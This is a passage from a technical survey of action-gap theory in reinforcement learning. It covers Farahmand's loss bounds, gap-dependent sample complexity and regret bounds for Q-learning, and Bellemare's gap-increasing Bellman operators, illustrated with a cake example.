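| $\zeta = 0.5$ | 0.089 | 0.0028 |
| $\zeta = 1$ | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| $\zeta = 2$ | 0.008 | 0.000008 |

Dividing the errors by 10 divides the bound by 10 if we assume nothing about the gaps, and by 100 if $\zeta = 1$. The theorem would give the chain walk's exponent of 1.85 if $\zeta$ were 0.85.

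The new bound is tighter than the classical one only when the errors are small enough to make up for $C$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $\zeta = 1$, $c_g = 1$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the new bound is 40 and the classical one is 4 at an error of 0.1. The two are equal at an error of 0.01, and at 0.001 the new bound is 0.004 and the classical one is 0.04. The theorem mainly describes how fast the loss disappears as estimates improve, and it may add nothing for a badly trained agent.

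### The proof

The argument starts from the identity for total loss. Write $F(x) = V^*(x) - Q^*(x,\hat\pi(x))$ for the shortfall in state $x$. Averaging over starting states gives

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\hat\pi;\rho) = \sum_{m\ge0}\gamma^m\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(X_m)\big]$$

where $X_m$ is the state after $m$ steps of the agent's own policy. The assumption about gaps concerns $\rho^*$, not the distribution of $X_m$, so the next step is a change of measure. No state is more than $c(m;\hat\pi)$ times as likely under the agent's policy as under $\rho^*$, and $F$ is never negative. Each expectation is therefore at most $c(m;\hat\pi)$ times the average of $F$ under $\rho^*$. Adding up the steps gives

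$$\mathrm{Loss}(\hat\pi;\rho) \le C(\rho,\rho^*)\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}\big[F(X)\big]$$

It remains to bound the average shortfall under $\rho^*$. By the half-gap rule in reverse, $F$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, and it is positive only in states whose gap lies between 0 and $2\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[F(X)] \le 2\varepsilon\;P_{\rho^*}\big(0 < g(X) \le 2\varepsilon\big) \le 2\varepsilon\,c_g(2\varepsilon)^\zeta$$

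The approximation error affects the bound in two ways. It limits how much value can be lost by choosing the wrong action, and it affects the share of states where that mistake is possible. The classical argument uses only the first effect.

Farahmand also gives a version for the worst starting state, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $C$, but it cannot hold in general. An agent that starts in a state where it picks the wrong action loses at least the gap there, which can be as large as $2\varepsilon$ no matter how rare such states are. The faster rate holds only for an average over states.

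### Errors measured on average, and value iteration

The largest error over all states is a harsh measure for a neural network, which may fit most states well and a few badly. Theorem 1 has a second part for the average error $\|\hat Q - Q^*\|_{p,\rho^*}$. For $p = 2$ this is the root-mean-square error over the two actions and over states from $\rho^*$. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\hat\pi;\rho) \le 2^{1+\frac{p(1+\zeta)}{p+\zeta}}\,c_g^{\frac{p-1}{p+\zeta}}\,C(\rho,\rho^*)\;\|\hat Q - Q^*\|_{p,\rho^*}^{\frac{p(1+\zeta)}{p+\zeta}}$$

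The proof splits the states at a threshold $t$. States with a gap below $t$ are rare by assumption. In a state with a gap above $t$, a flip can happen only if the two actions' errors add up to more than $t$, and a small average error limits how often they do. Choosing $t$ to balance the two parts gives the exponent.

With $\zeta = 1$ the exponent is 2 for the largest error and 4/3 for the root-mean-square error. For the mean absolute error it is 1 whatever $\zeta$ is, so favourable gaps don't improve the rate. The mean error can be small even when a few errors are very large, and these can flip the greedy action even where the gap is wide. Networks that train on squared error fall under the root-mean-square case, so their guaranteed exponent is smaller than $1+\zeta$.

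Theorem 1 takes the error relative to $Q^*$ as given, and an agent cannot observe that error. Theorem 2 replaces it with errors made along the way. In approximate value iteration, each new estimate $\hat Q_{k+1}$ is a fit to $T\hat Q_k$, the result of applying the Bellman operator to the previous one. Call the error of that fit $\varepsilon_k = T\hat Q_k - \hat Q_{k+1}$. After $K$ iterations, for root-mean-square errors,

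$$\mathrm{Loss} \le 2\Big(\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big)^{\frac{2(1+\zeta)}{2+\zeta}} c_g^{\frac{1}{2+\zeta}}\,C(\rho,\rho^*)\;E^{\frac{1+\zeta}{2+\zeta}}, \qquad E = \sum_{k<K}\alpha_k\|\varepsilon_k\|_{2,\rho^*}^2 + \alpha_K(2Q_{\max})^2$$

$Q_{\max}$ bounds the size of the values, and the last term of $E$ is the remaining error from the starting estimate. The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1 and are proportional to $\gamma^{K-k-1}$, so recent errors count most. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an error made 20 iterations before the last one has 36% of the last error's weight.

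An earlier bound by Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, which did not use gaps, scales with the squared error $E$ as $E^{1/2}$. In the 2011 bound the exponent is $(1+\zeta)/(2+\zeta)$, which is ⅔ at $\zeta = 1$ and approaches 1 as $\zeta$ grows. If better fits reduce $E$ by a factor of 100, the earlier bound falls by a factor of 10 and the 2011 bound, at $\zeta = 1$, by a factor of about 22.

A weakness of the printed proof of Theorem 2 is that it only limits how far the estimates can fall below $Q^*$. It traces errors back along the optimal policy, which leaves $\rho^*$ unchanged. Overestimates, however, propagate along the actions with the highest estimated values, because the maximum in the Bellman operator selects them. Bounding them requires another concentrability constant for those paths, which would make the bound larger but leave the exponent the same.

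### What the bound requires

The concentrability coefficient is the most demanding part of the theorem, because it is infinite if any policy can reach a state that the optimal policy never visits in the long run. For example, an optimal walking robot doesn't fall, so $\rho^*$ gives no weight to lying on the ground. Some policies do fall, so the bound is infinite however good the estimates are. The proof needs the ratios only for the agent's own policy, so a robot that already walks safely could still have a finite bound, but nobody knows the agent's policy in advance.

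Farahmand left open how $\zeta$ depends on a problem's rewards and transitions. The previous section partly answers this for short time steps, where the gap is about $\lambda\,\Delta t$ and $\lambda$ is the rate of loss. The share of states with a gap below $t$ is then the share with $\lambda$ below $t/\Delta t$, so $\zeta$ doesn't change with the step length, but $c_g$ grows like $(1/\Delta t)^\zeta$. The coefficient $C$ also grows, like $1/\Delta t$, because more steps fit into each second. At $\zeta = 1$ and a fixed error in the values, going from 1 to 60 decisions a second multiplies the bound by about 3,600. The loss cannot rise that far because it cannot exceed the loss from always choosing wrongly, so the bound soon stops being informative.

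The restriction to two actions was the easiest to remove. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* proves a version that uses the smallest positive gap in each state. If the greedy action is suboptimal, its shortfall is at least that gap and at most $2\varepsilon$, so the greedy action can be suboptimal only where the smallest positive gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. The rest of the argument still holds, even when several actions tie for best. Hu and colleagues use a similar condition to relate lost performance to the number of samples, as the next section discusses.

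With a continuous range of actions, such as the torque on a joint, the gap usually vanishes, because when $Q^*$ changes smoothly with the action, there are always actions almost as good as the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the gap with a growth condition, which requires an action at distance $d$ from the nearest optimal action to be worse by at least an amount of order $g_p(x)\,d^p$. The coefficient $g_p(x)$ measures how sharply the values fall away from the optimum in state $x$. A second condition limits the share of states where $g_p(x)$ is small, which are now the hard states because their values are nearly flat around the best action.

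### Gaps as weights for a classifier

A policy can be much simpler than its value function. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) used action gaps to take advantage of this in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*. Their method alternates between estimating the Q-values of the current policy, by any method, and training a classifier to pick good actions across the whole state space. The classifier becomes the next policy.

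An ordinary classifier counts every mistake equally. Theirs weights a mistake in state $x$ by the estimated gap there:

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat g(X_i)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\pi(X_i) \ne \hat a(X_i)\big]$$

where $\hat a(x)$ is the greedy action and $\hat g(x)$ the gap, both under the estimated values. Suppose a classifier has to choose one action for a group of three states. Left is better by 0.1 in two of them, and right is better by 5 in the third. A majority vote picks left and gives up 5. The weighted rule picks right and gives up 0.2.

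Farahmand and colleagues tested the weighted loss on a chain walk of 200 states with two rewarding regions, where the reward per step was 1 in one region and 0.1 in the other. It could do significantly better than plain value-based methods, and also better than a classifier that counted all mistakes equally.

Their first theorem bounds the expected gap-weighted loss of the new policy by a sum of four terms. The first is the error of the best policy in the classifier's class. The second depends on the capacity of that class, measured by its VC dimension $d$. With $n$ sampled states, it shrinks like $d\log n/n$, compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$ in earlier analyses. The third is a small term for the confidence level. The fourth is the largest error in the estimated Q-values, raised to the power $1+\zeta$, so the bound is still tighter when small gaps are rare. This error only has to be small at the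 sampled states, which is a weaker requirement than being small at all states.

This result requires a stronger assumption. The limit on small gaps must hold, with the same constants, for the values of every policy in the class, not only for $Q^*$. The method works with any number of actions, but the analysis still covers only two. A second theorem covers many rounds and shows that errors in later rounds matter more, so Farahmand and colleagues recommend using most of the data and computing time in the last rounds.

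### The gaps an agent faces during training

$Q^*$ determines which actions are right, but during training an agent ranks actions by its current estimates, whose gaps can be quite different from those of $Q^*$. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses this case for robot-navigation methods that learn only state values. The agent scores each action by adding the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state. It trains the value network on the outcomes of the actions it takes, so a wrong choice also distorts what the network learns.

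Two things push the scores away from the values the agent is meant to follow. Its prediction of rewards and next states may be wrong, by up to $\eta$, and the network that picks actions may have drifted by up to $\delta$ from the frozen copy that supplies the training targets. Together they move a score by at most $\Lambda = \gamma\delta + \eta$. As in the 2011 proof, the choice can change only where the gap, now the gap under the frozen network, is at most $2\Lambda$. Kolomeytsev assumes that at most a share $C_m u^\alpha$ of the training states has such a gap of at most $u$. Leaving out random exploration, the error that wrong choices add to one update is then at most

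$$C_m^{1/r}\,(2\Lambda)^{1+\alpha/r}$$

when one measures it in the $r$-norm, with $r$ between 1 and 2. For the mean absolute error this is the exponent $1+\alpha$ again. For the root-mean-square error it is $1+\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 1$, $C_m = 1$ and $\Lambda = 0.1$, the two bounds are 0.04 and 0.089.

The assumption is harder to check than the 2011 one, because it has to hold for every frozen network that training produces. If it holds for all $u$ down to zero with $\alpha > 0$, it also rules out ties in all but a negligible share of states. Kolomeytsev therefore proves that if the frozen network's action values are within $\delta^*$ of $Q^*$, its gaps are at most $u$ only in states where the true gap is at most $u + 2\delta^*$. A condition on the true gaps then carries over to the network's gaps, with the share of exact ties as a separate term. The exponent stays the same if there are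 no ties and $\delta^*$ is at most a constant times $\Lambda$, which means the values must already be nearly right.

He also proves that the exponent is the best possible for a single step. The proof uses a line of states with positions $s$ between 0 and 1. Two actions lead to outcomes whose true values differ in proportion to $s$, and the drift raises the worse one and lowers the better one by $\delta$. The agent then chooses wrongly exactly in the states where the gap is below $2\Lambda$. For $\alpha = 1$ and the mean absolute error, the resulting error is half the upper bound, so the exponent of $\Lambda$ cannot be larger. It remains open whether the total loss over many steps can also reach the bound, with the worst coverage and the worst gaps at the same time.

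Without a condition on the gaps, the loss can again grow linearly with the error. In a second construction, with three steps and two actions, only the predicted rewards are inexact, and they are off by $\eta$. The final policy loses almost $2\gamma\eta$ however long the agent trains. As in Li's example, the construction includes a gap just small enough for the error to reverse the ranking of the actions.

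### Gaps of the problem and gaps of the learning rule

The gaps in Farahmand's theorem are those of $Q^*$, which the rewards and transitions fix before any learning begins. The theorem can therefore be used to compare problems with different gaps, but not to compare learning rules on the same problem or to argue for widening the gaps.

The proof does show what a gap-widening rule would need to achieve. Baird's advantage learning, for example, leaves state values alone and divides every shortfall by a constant $K$ below 1. Suppose an agent learns these stretched values with a largest error of $\varepsilon'$. It can then choose wrongly only where the stretched gap is at most $2\varepsilon'$, which means a true gap of at most $2K\varepsilon'$. The same steps as before give

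$$\mathrm{Loss} \le c_g\,C(\rho,\rho^*)\,(2K\varepsilon')^{1+\zeta}$$

If $K = 0.1$, $\zeta = 1$ and stretching does not increase the errors, the bound is 100 times smaller. If the errors also grow tenfold, the bound does not change. Multiplying all the rewards by ten is an example of the second case, because it makes every gap and every error in the fitted values ten times larger, and the agent chooses exactly as it did before.

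## How gaps set the amount of data needed

Farahmand's theorem takes the size of the errors as given. When the errors come from random samples, an agent can shrink them by collecting more data, and the gaps determine how much data it needs to choose well.

### Telling two actions apart

Suppose an agent tries each of two actions $n$ times, and every outcome has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The average for each action then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The worse action has the higher average with probability $\Phi(-g\sqrt{n/2})$, by the flip formula from the first section, where $g$ is the gap. This probability is 1% when $n \approx 10.8/g^2$.

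| Gap | Tries of each action for 99% certainty | Value lost on the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 108 |
| 0.01 | 108,000 | 1,080 |

A gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data, even with the best sampling strategy. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) derives the smallest average number of tries needed to compare two Gaussian actions with known noise. With a standard deviation of 1 and a small permitted failure probability $\delta$, the agent needs about $8\ln(1/\delta)/g^2$ tries in total on average, even if it can stop as soon as the data are clear enough.

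The last column grows only as $1/g$, because each try of the worse action loses just $g$. This loss is what matters in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and there are no states to move between. The agent's regret is the total value it loses compared with always taking the best action. Over $N$ rounds, a good agent has to reduce the chance of a lasting mistake to about $1/N$. Because Gaussian tails are thin, this takes only about $\log N/g^2$ tries of the worse action, so the regret is about $\log N/g$.

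The regret also can't exceed $gN$, so the worst gap is again an intermediate one, about $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, which gives a regret of about $\sqrt{N\log N}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 140 at a gap of 0.1 and about 3,700 at the worst gap, 0.004. Bounds that hold for every problem therefore grow roughly as $\sqrt N$, while bounds that use the gap grow as $\log N$.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

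Sometimes the agent cannot experiment and has only $n$ recorded transitions from an earlier policy, such as medical records of past treatments. A common method is fitted Q-iteration, a form of approximate value iteration that fits each new estimate to the Q-learning targets of the recorded transitions. Earlier analyses bounded the lost performance by a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which the error in the value estimates shrinks. Hu and colleagues proved that the lost performance usually shrinks faster.

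Their margin assumption is a relative of action-gap regularity. For every policy $\pi$ that the method could output, and every $t > 0$,

$$P_{d^\pi}\big(0 < g(X) \le t\big) \le (t/t_0)^\zeta$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of the states that $\pi$ visits and $t_0$ is a constant. Because the assumption covers the states of every such policy, and not only those of the optimal one, a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of Farahmand's concentrability coefficient. Hu and colleagues also require that large errors be rare. For any state and action, the chance of an error of $u$ or more must be at most $C\exp(-u^2/a_n^2)$ once $u$ reaches $a_n$, the typical size of an error. If $a_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the expected loss shrinks as $n^{-(1+\zeta)/2}$.

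| Margin | Rate of the loss | Data for a loss ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| $\zeta = 0$ (no assumption) | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as much |
| $\zeta = 1$ | $n^{-1}$ | 10 times as much |
| $\zeta = 2$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | 4.6 times as much |
| No gap below a fixed minimum | exponential in $n$ | a fixed extra amount |

The proof sorts states by the agent's possible loss there. States where this loss is at most $2a_n$ contribute about $a_n^{1+\zeta}$ in total, as in Farahmand's proof. A loss of about $2^i a_n$ requires an error of at least $2^{i-1}a_n$, whose probability falls like $\exp(-4^{i-1})$. This probability falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in both the loss and the share of states, so the whole sum is still of order $a_n^{1+\zeta}$. In most states the policy is right even though the estimates are still wrong by about $a_n$. There is no such speed-up for estimating a given policy's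 value, because every error then counts.

Hu and colleagues showed that $\zeta = 1$ holds when $Q^*$ is linear in features of the state and no policy concentrates too heavily on a few feature values. They expect the same in most problems with continuous states. A finite table always has a smallest positive gap, which gives the exponential rate.

They also ran fitted Q-iteration on a simulated problem with two actions and states in the unit square, using between 64 and 512 transitions and 70 datasets of each size. The loss fell as $n^{-0.96}$ (±0.08 in the exponent at 75% confidence), close to the predicted $1/n$. They tested only one randomly drawn problem, and the linear functions could represent $Q^*$ exactly.

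The constants are much less favorable than the rates. In the tabular bound, the exponent is proportional to $n$ times the square of the smallest gap, so the amount of data needed again grows as one over the gap squared. For ten states and two actions that the data cover evenly, with rewards up to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a smallest gap of 0.1, the theorem applies only with at least about $3\times10^{17}$ transitions.

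The result also assumes that the data cover every direction in the feature space and that the function class is complete, meaning that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Completeness rules out approximation error. If the class only contains $Q^*$, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of features or the planning horizon, even with good coverage.

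### What optimism contributes

If early bad luck makes the best action look poor, a greedy agent that gathers its own data can stop trying that action and never collect the samples that would correct its estimate. Optimistic algorithms avoid this by adding a bonus to each estimate. The bonus starts large and shrinks with every visit, so that with high probability the estimate $\hat Q$, including the bonus, stays above $Q^*$.

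Suppose such an agent takes a suboptimal action $a$ in state $x$. It does so because $\hat Q(x,a)$ is the highest estimate there, so it is at least the estimate for the best action, which is at least $V^*(x)$. Hence

$$\hat Q(x,a) - Q^*(x,a) \ge V^*(x) - Q^*(x,a)$$

The agent can choose a suboptimal action only while it overestimates that action's value by at least the action's gap, meaning how much less the action is worth than the best one. Each such choice yields data that reduces the overestimate, so the number of suboptimal choices is limited.

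*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) analyses Q-learning without exploration bonuses. One version uses Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\hat Q/\lambda)$ and slowly lowers the temperature $\lambda$. Its regret bound after $N$ steps contains the term $N^{1-b\,\Delta_{\min}/2}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive gap and $b$ sets how fast the temperature falls. The agent needs a small $b$ to explore enough. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards up to 1 and a gap of 0.1, the exponent is at least 0.9999, so the bound grows almost linearly with $N$. A smoothed form of ε-greedy exploration has a bound of nearly $N^{9/10}$ whatever the gap, compared with $\sqrt N$ for optimistic methods. These are upper bounds, so actual regret may be much lower,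 but Boltzmann exploration with a steadily falling temperature is known to be suboptimal in bandit problems.

### Regret bounds that use the gaps

The online results below are for tabular problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. After $K$ episodes the agent has taken $N = HK$ steps. Its regret is the sum over episodes of the optimal value minus the value of the policy it followed. By the identity for total loss, this equals the expected sum of the shortfalls $\Delta_h(x,a) = V_h^*(x) - Q_h^*(x,a)$ of all the actions taken, where $h$ is the step within the episode.

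Earlier logarithmic bounds held only after a very large number of steps or depended on how long the agent takes to travel between states. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, removed both restrictions for an optimistic algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities. Up to a constant, its regret is at most

$$\Big[\sum_{(x,a)\ \text{suboptimal}} \frac{H^3}{\Delta(x,a)} + \frac{H^3\,|Z|}{\Delta_{\min}} + H^4SA\max(S,H)\log\frac{SAH}{\Delta_{\min}}\Big]\log(SAHN)$$

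Here $\Delta(x,a)$ is the action's smallest shortfall over the steps of the episode, and $|Z|$ counts the state-action pairs that are optimal at some step. As in the bandit result, each suboptimal action adds about one over its gap to the sum. The last term in the brackets accounts for the start-up phase and hardly depends on the gaps. When there are few episodes, a second version of the bound, which grows as $\sqrt N$, is smaller.

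The analysis is harder than for a bandit because overestimating later states can make an action look good. Simchowitz and Jamieson separate the optimism that arises at the current step from the optimism that arises later. When the agent takes a suboptimal action, either the current part is at least of order $\Delta/H$, or the later part makes up nearly all of the overestimate. In the second case, the proof absorbs the current part into the later part, which enlarges the later part by a factor of about $1+1/H$. Over $H$ steps these factors multiply to a constant, so ignoring the small errors loosens the bound by only that constant.

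The term $|Z|/\Delta_{\min}$ is surprising because $|Z|$ is usually at least about as large as $S$, so a single near-tie can add $S$ times as much regret as it would in a bandit. Simchowitz and Jamieson proved that the existing optimistic algorithms cannot avoid this extra regret. In their example, episodes last two steps, one state has a gap of $\varepsilon$, and every other gap is at least ½. The reciprocals of the gaps add up to about $S + 1/\varepsilon$, but the regret is at least of order $S/\varepsilon$.

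The factor can arise as follows. Suppose the worse action leads to $S$ states with equal probability. After $n$ tries the agent has seen each state about $n/S$ times, so each has a bonus of about $\sqrt{S/n}$. Random errors of that size would largely cancel in the average, but the bonuses are all positive, so their average is also about $\sqrt{S/n}$. The agent keeps taking the worse action until this average falls below $\varepsilon$, which takes $S/\varepsilon^2$ tries, losing $\varepsilon$ each time.

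Yang, Yang and Du (2020), in *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret*, extended gap-dependent bounds to Q-learning itself, which stores no transition probabilities and so needs much less memory. They analysed an existing version that starts every estimate at $H$ and adds a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, up to a logarithm, on the $t$-th visit. Its expected regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^6SA}{\Delta_{\min}}\log(SAN)$$

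The algorithm already had a $\sqrt N$ guarantee, and one can run it without knowing $\Delta_{\min}$. The proof bounds the number of times the overestimate lies between $2^{i-1}\Delta_{\min}$ and $2^i\Delta_{\min}$. This number is at most of order $H^6SA/(4^i\Delta_{\min}^2)$, up to a logarithm, and each occurrence adds at most $2^i\Delta_{\min}$ to the regret. Summing the products over $i$ leaves one factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}$, as in the bandit example. With discounting, $H^6$ becomes $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is $10^{12}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

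### How much still depends on the smallest gap

The 2020 bound charges every state and action as if its gap were the smallest in the whole problem. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, removed this for the same algorithm. In simplified form, their bound is of order

$$\Big[\sum_{\Delta_h(x,a)>0}\frac{H^5}{\Delta_h(x,a)} + \frac{H^5\,|Z_{\text{opt}}|}{\Delta_{\min}}\Big]\log(SAN) + SAH^3$$

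where $|Z_{\text{opt}}|$ counts the optimal combinations of state, action and step. Suboptimal actions now enter with their own gaps, and only the optimal ones are still multiplied by $1/\Delta_{\min}$. The improvement comes from treating the two groups separately, because the agent takes suboptimal actions only about $\log N$ times and optimal ones without limit.

Suppose a problem has 100 states, 20 actions and 10 steps, with one best action in each state at each step. One suboptimal action, in one state at one step, has a gap of 0.001, and all the others have gaps of 0.5. Leaving out the factor $H^5$ and the logarithm, which both bounds share, the 2020 bound is 20 million. In the 2025 bound, the sum over suboptimal actions is about 39,000 and the other term is 1 million. This total is about 19 times smaller than the 2020 bound, but the single near-tie still accounts for almost all of it.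 The 2019 lower bound implies that this kind of optimism cannot do much better, since some dependence on $S/\Delta_{\min}$ has to remain.

Removing the remaining term requires a different way of exploring. AMB, an algorithm Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps an upper and a lower bound on each value and drops an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. If several actions remain, it takes the one with the widest interval between its bounds. If only one remains, it uses the rewards it receives in place of estimates. Zhang and colleagues found and fixed an error in its update rule and another in its proof. In the corrected bound, $1/\Delta_{\min}$ applies only to the optimal actions in states where several actions tie for best. The example has no ties, so only the 39,000 would remain. Tied actions are equally good to take, but they make learning harder here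 because the algorithm can never rule any of them out.

The experiments compared four algorithms on random problems with up to 15 states, 10 actions and 20 million episodes, using smaller bonuses than the theory requires. The repaired AMB beat the original, but plain optimistic Q-learning had the lowest regret, so a better bound did not mean better results here.

The amount of data needed depends on noise as well as the gap. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) contrasts gap-dependent bounds with bounds that grow as $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\cdot K}$, where Var measures the randomness of the problem and $K$ is the number of episodes. The variance-based bounds are informative when a problem is nearly deterministic, while gap-dependent bounds grow much more slowly once there are many episodes.

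*Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) combines the two for Q-learning, with bonuses that depend on how much the value of the next state has varied. When transitions are deterministic, the dependence on the smallest gap falls from $1/\Delta_{\min}$ to $1/\Delta_{\min}^{1/3}$. At a gap of 0.001, this factor is 10 instead of 1,000.

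### Beyond tables

Some of this theory carries over to linear function classes, where the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) proved a regret bound of order $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min} + d^6H^5$, up to logarithms, for an optimistic algorithm in this setting. They also showed that every algorithm has regret of at least order $dH^3\log K/\Delta_{\min}$ on some such problem. Neither bound depends on the number of states, which may be infinite.

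The bound still requires a smallest positive gap, and many problems with continuous states have none. If the gap shrinks smoothly to zero where the best action changes, as in two of the left-or-right examples in the previous section, $\Delta_{\min} = 0$ and the bound is infinite. The margin assumption can hold in this case, because it only requires near-ties to be rare.

None of these theorems covers deep networks. Tabular algorithms compute their bonuses from visit counts, which are of little use when almost no screen recurs, and DQN uses no bonuses. Its network may be unable to represent the result of a Bellman update, so the completeness assumption can fail, and more data does not remove the resulting approximation error.

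## Learning rules that widen the gap: the operators of 2015 and 2016

The bounds in the last two sections take the gaps of $Q^*$ as given, so an agent can only improve its choices by reducing its errors. In December 2015 Bellemare and colleagues proposed changing the gaps instead. Their updates lead to the same state values and best actions as the Bellman operator, but give the other actions lower values.

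### The cake example

For a suboptimal action, $Q^*(x,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ once and acting optimally from then on, even if the agent comes straight back to $x$. But if errors make $a$ the greedy action in $x$, an agent with a fixed policy takes it on every visit, so $Q^*$ understates how much return the agent loses. Bellemare and colleagues call $Q^*$ inconsistent for this reason.

They illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the agent in state 1. Eating cake gives a reward of 1, but half the time it moves the agent to state 2, a bad state that it can never leave. The value of state 2 is $-2(1+e)/\gamma$, whatever the agent does there. With $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about −2.44. An agent that always abstains gets 0, and

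$$Q^*(1,\text{cake}) = 1 + 0.9\,\big(\tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot(-2.44)\big) = -0.1$$

Abstaining is therefore optimal, and the action gap is 0.1. But an agent that mistakenly prefers cake will eat it at every opportunity, so its value in state 1 satisfies $V = -0.1 + 0.45\,V$, which gives $V = -0.1/0.55 \approx -0.18$. The identity for total loss gives the same figure, because the expected discounted number of times the agent makes this choice is 1.82, and it loses 0.1 each time.

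One could define every action value as the return from repeating that action on each later visit to the state. This would give a gap of 0.18, but every pair of state and action would then have its own policy to evaluate. The consistent Bellman operator is a cheap approximation that repeats the action only when the agent stays where it is:

$$T_C Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[x'\ne x]\,\max_b Q(x',b) + \mathbb{1}[x'=x]\,Q(x,a)\Big]$$

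Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In state 1 the value of cake now converges to the solution of $Q = -0.1 + 0.45\,Q$, which is −0.18, and the value of abstaining stays at 0. If the two estimates have independent Gaussian errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.18 reduces the probability that the agent picks cake from 24% to 10%.

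### Two properties and a theorem

Bellemare and colleagues define two properties that a replacement for the Bellman operator should have. Let $T'$ be the new operator, $Q_0$ any starting table, $Q_{k+1} = T'Q_k$ and $V_k(x) = \max_b Q_k(x,b)$.

- $T'$ is *optimality-preserving* if $V_k(x)$ converges to $V^*(x)$ in every state, and the value of every suboptimal action eventually stays below $V^*(x)$ by some margin.
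- $T'$ is *gap-increasing* if, for every action, the lowest level to which the shortfall $V_k(x) - Q_k(x,a)$ keeps returning is at least $V^*(x) - Q^*(x,a)$.

The Bellman operator satisfies both conditions, since it does not change the gaps of $Q^*$. An operator is strictly gap-increasing if it increases the shortfall of at least one action.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives a simple test for both properties. It requires a constant $\alpha$, at least 0 and less than 1, such that for every table $Q$, state $x$ and action $a$,

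$$TQ(x,a) - \alpha\,\big[V(x) - Q(x,a)\big] \;\le\; T'Q(x,a) \;\le\; TQ(x,a)$$

The right-hand side prevents the new update from assigning an action a higher value than the Bellman update does. The left-hand side limits how far below the Bellman update the new value can fall. The allowed reduction is large for an action whose current value is far below the greedy action's, and zero for the greedy action, because it has no shortfall.

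Convergence proofs in this field usually rely on the operator being a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two tables closer together, as the Bellman operator does. Operators that pass the test need not be contractions. Take the lowest update the floor allows, with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.9$, and an action $a$ that always leads from $x$ to another state $x'$. Suppose $V(x')$ and $Q(x,a)$ are each higher by 1 in the second of two tables, and $V(x)$ is lower by 1. After one update, the tables' values for $a$ in $x$ differ by 2.7 instead of 1. The proof therefore does not rely on contraction.

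1. **No action value ends up above $Q^*$.** The Bellman operator gives larger outputs for larger inputs, and $T'$ never exceeds it. So $k$ updates with $T'$ give values no higher than $k$ updates with $T$, which converge to $Q^*$.
2. **The state values converge.** Let $a$ be the greedy action in $x$ after $k$ updates. Its shortfall is zero, so the floor and the ceiling meet and $T'$ equals $T$ there. The ceiling also applied at the previous update, so $TQ_{k-1}(x,a)$ was at least $V_k(x)$. Together these give
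$$V_{k+1}(x) \ge V_k(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_k(x') - V_{k-1}(x')\big]$$
Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that update $k+1$ can lower a state value by at most $\gamma^k$ times the largest change in the first update. The sum of all later falls goes to zero as $k$ grows. A bounded sequence with this property cannot keep oscillating, so $V_k$ converges to some $\tilde V$, which by step 1 is at most $V^*$.
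3. **The limit is $V^*$.** Let $\tilde Q(x,a)$ be the highest level to which an action value keeps returning. In the limit the floor becomes $T\tilde Q(x,a) \le (1-\alpha)\,\tilde Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\tilde V(x)$. The right-hand side is at most $\tilde V(x)$, so no action's Bellman update exceeds $\tilde V(x)$. The ceiling implies that the best one is at least $\tilde V(x)$. Hence $\tilde V(x) = \max_a T\tilde Q(x,a)$. This is the Bellman equation, which only $V^*$ solves.
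4. **The gaps are at least as wide.** State values converge to $V^*$, while by step 1 action values end at or below $Q^*$. Every shortfall is therefore at least as large as before, and suboptimal actions stay suboptimal.

The best action can still lose value for a while. Suppose the agent always stays in one state, where one action gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0.9, and early errors have left the better action's estimated value 1 below the other's. With the lowest update the floor allows at $\alpha = 0.9$, this shortfall $D$ becomes $0.9D - 0.1$ after each update. It falls to 0.8, then 0.62, and the better action first has the higher estimate after the seventh update. With the Bellman operator, this would take one update.

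### Outside the conditions

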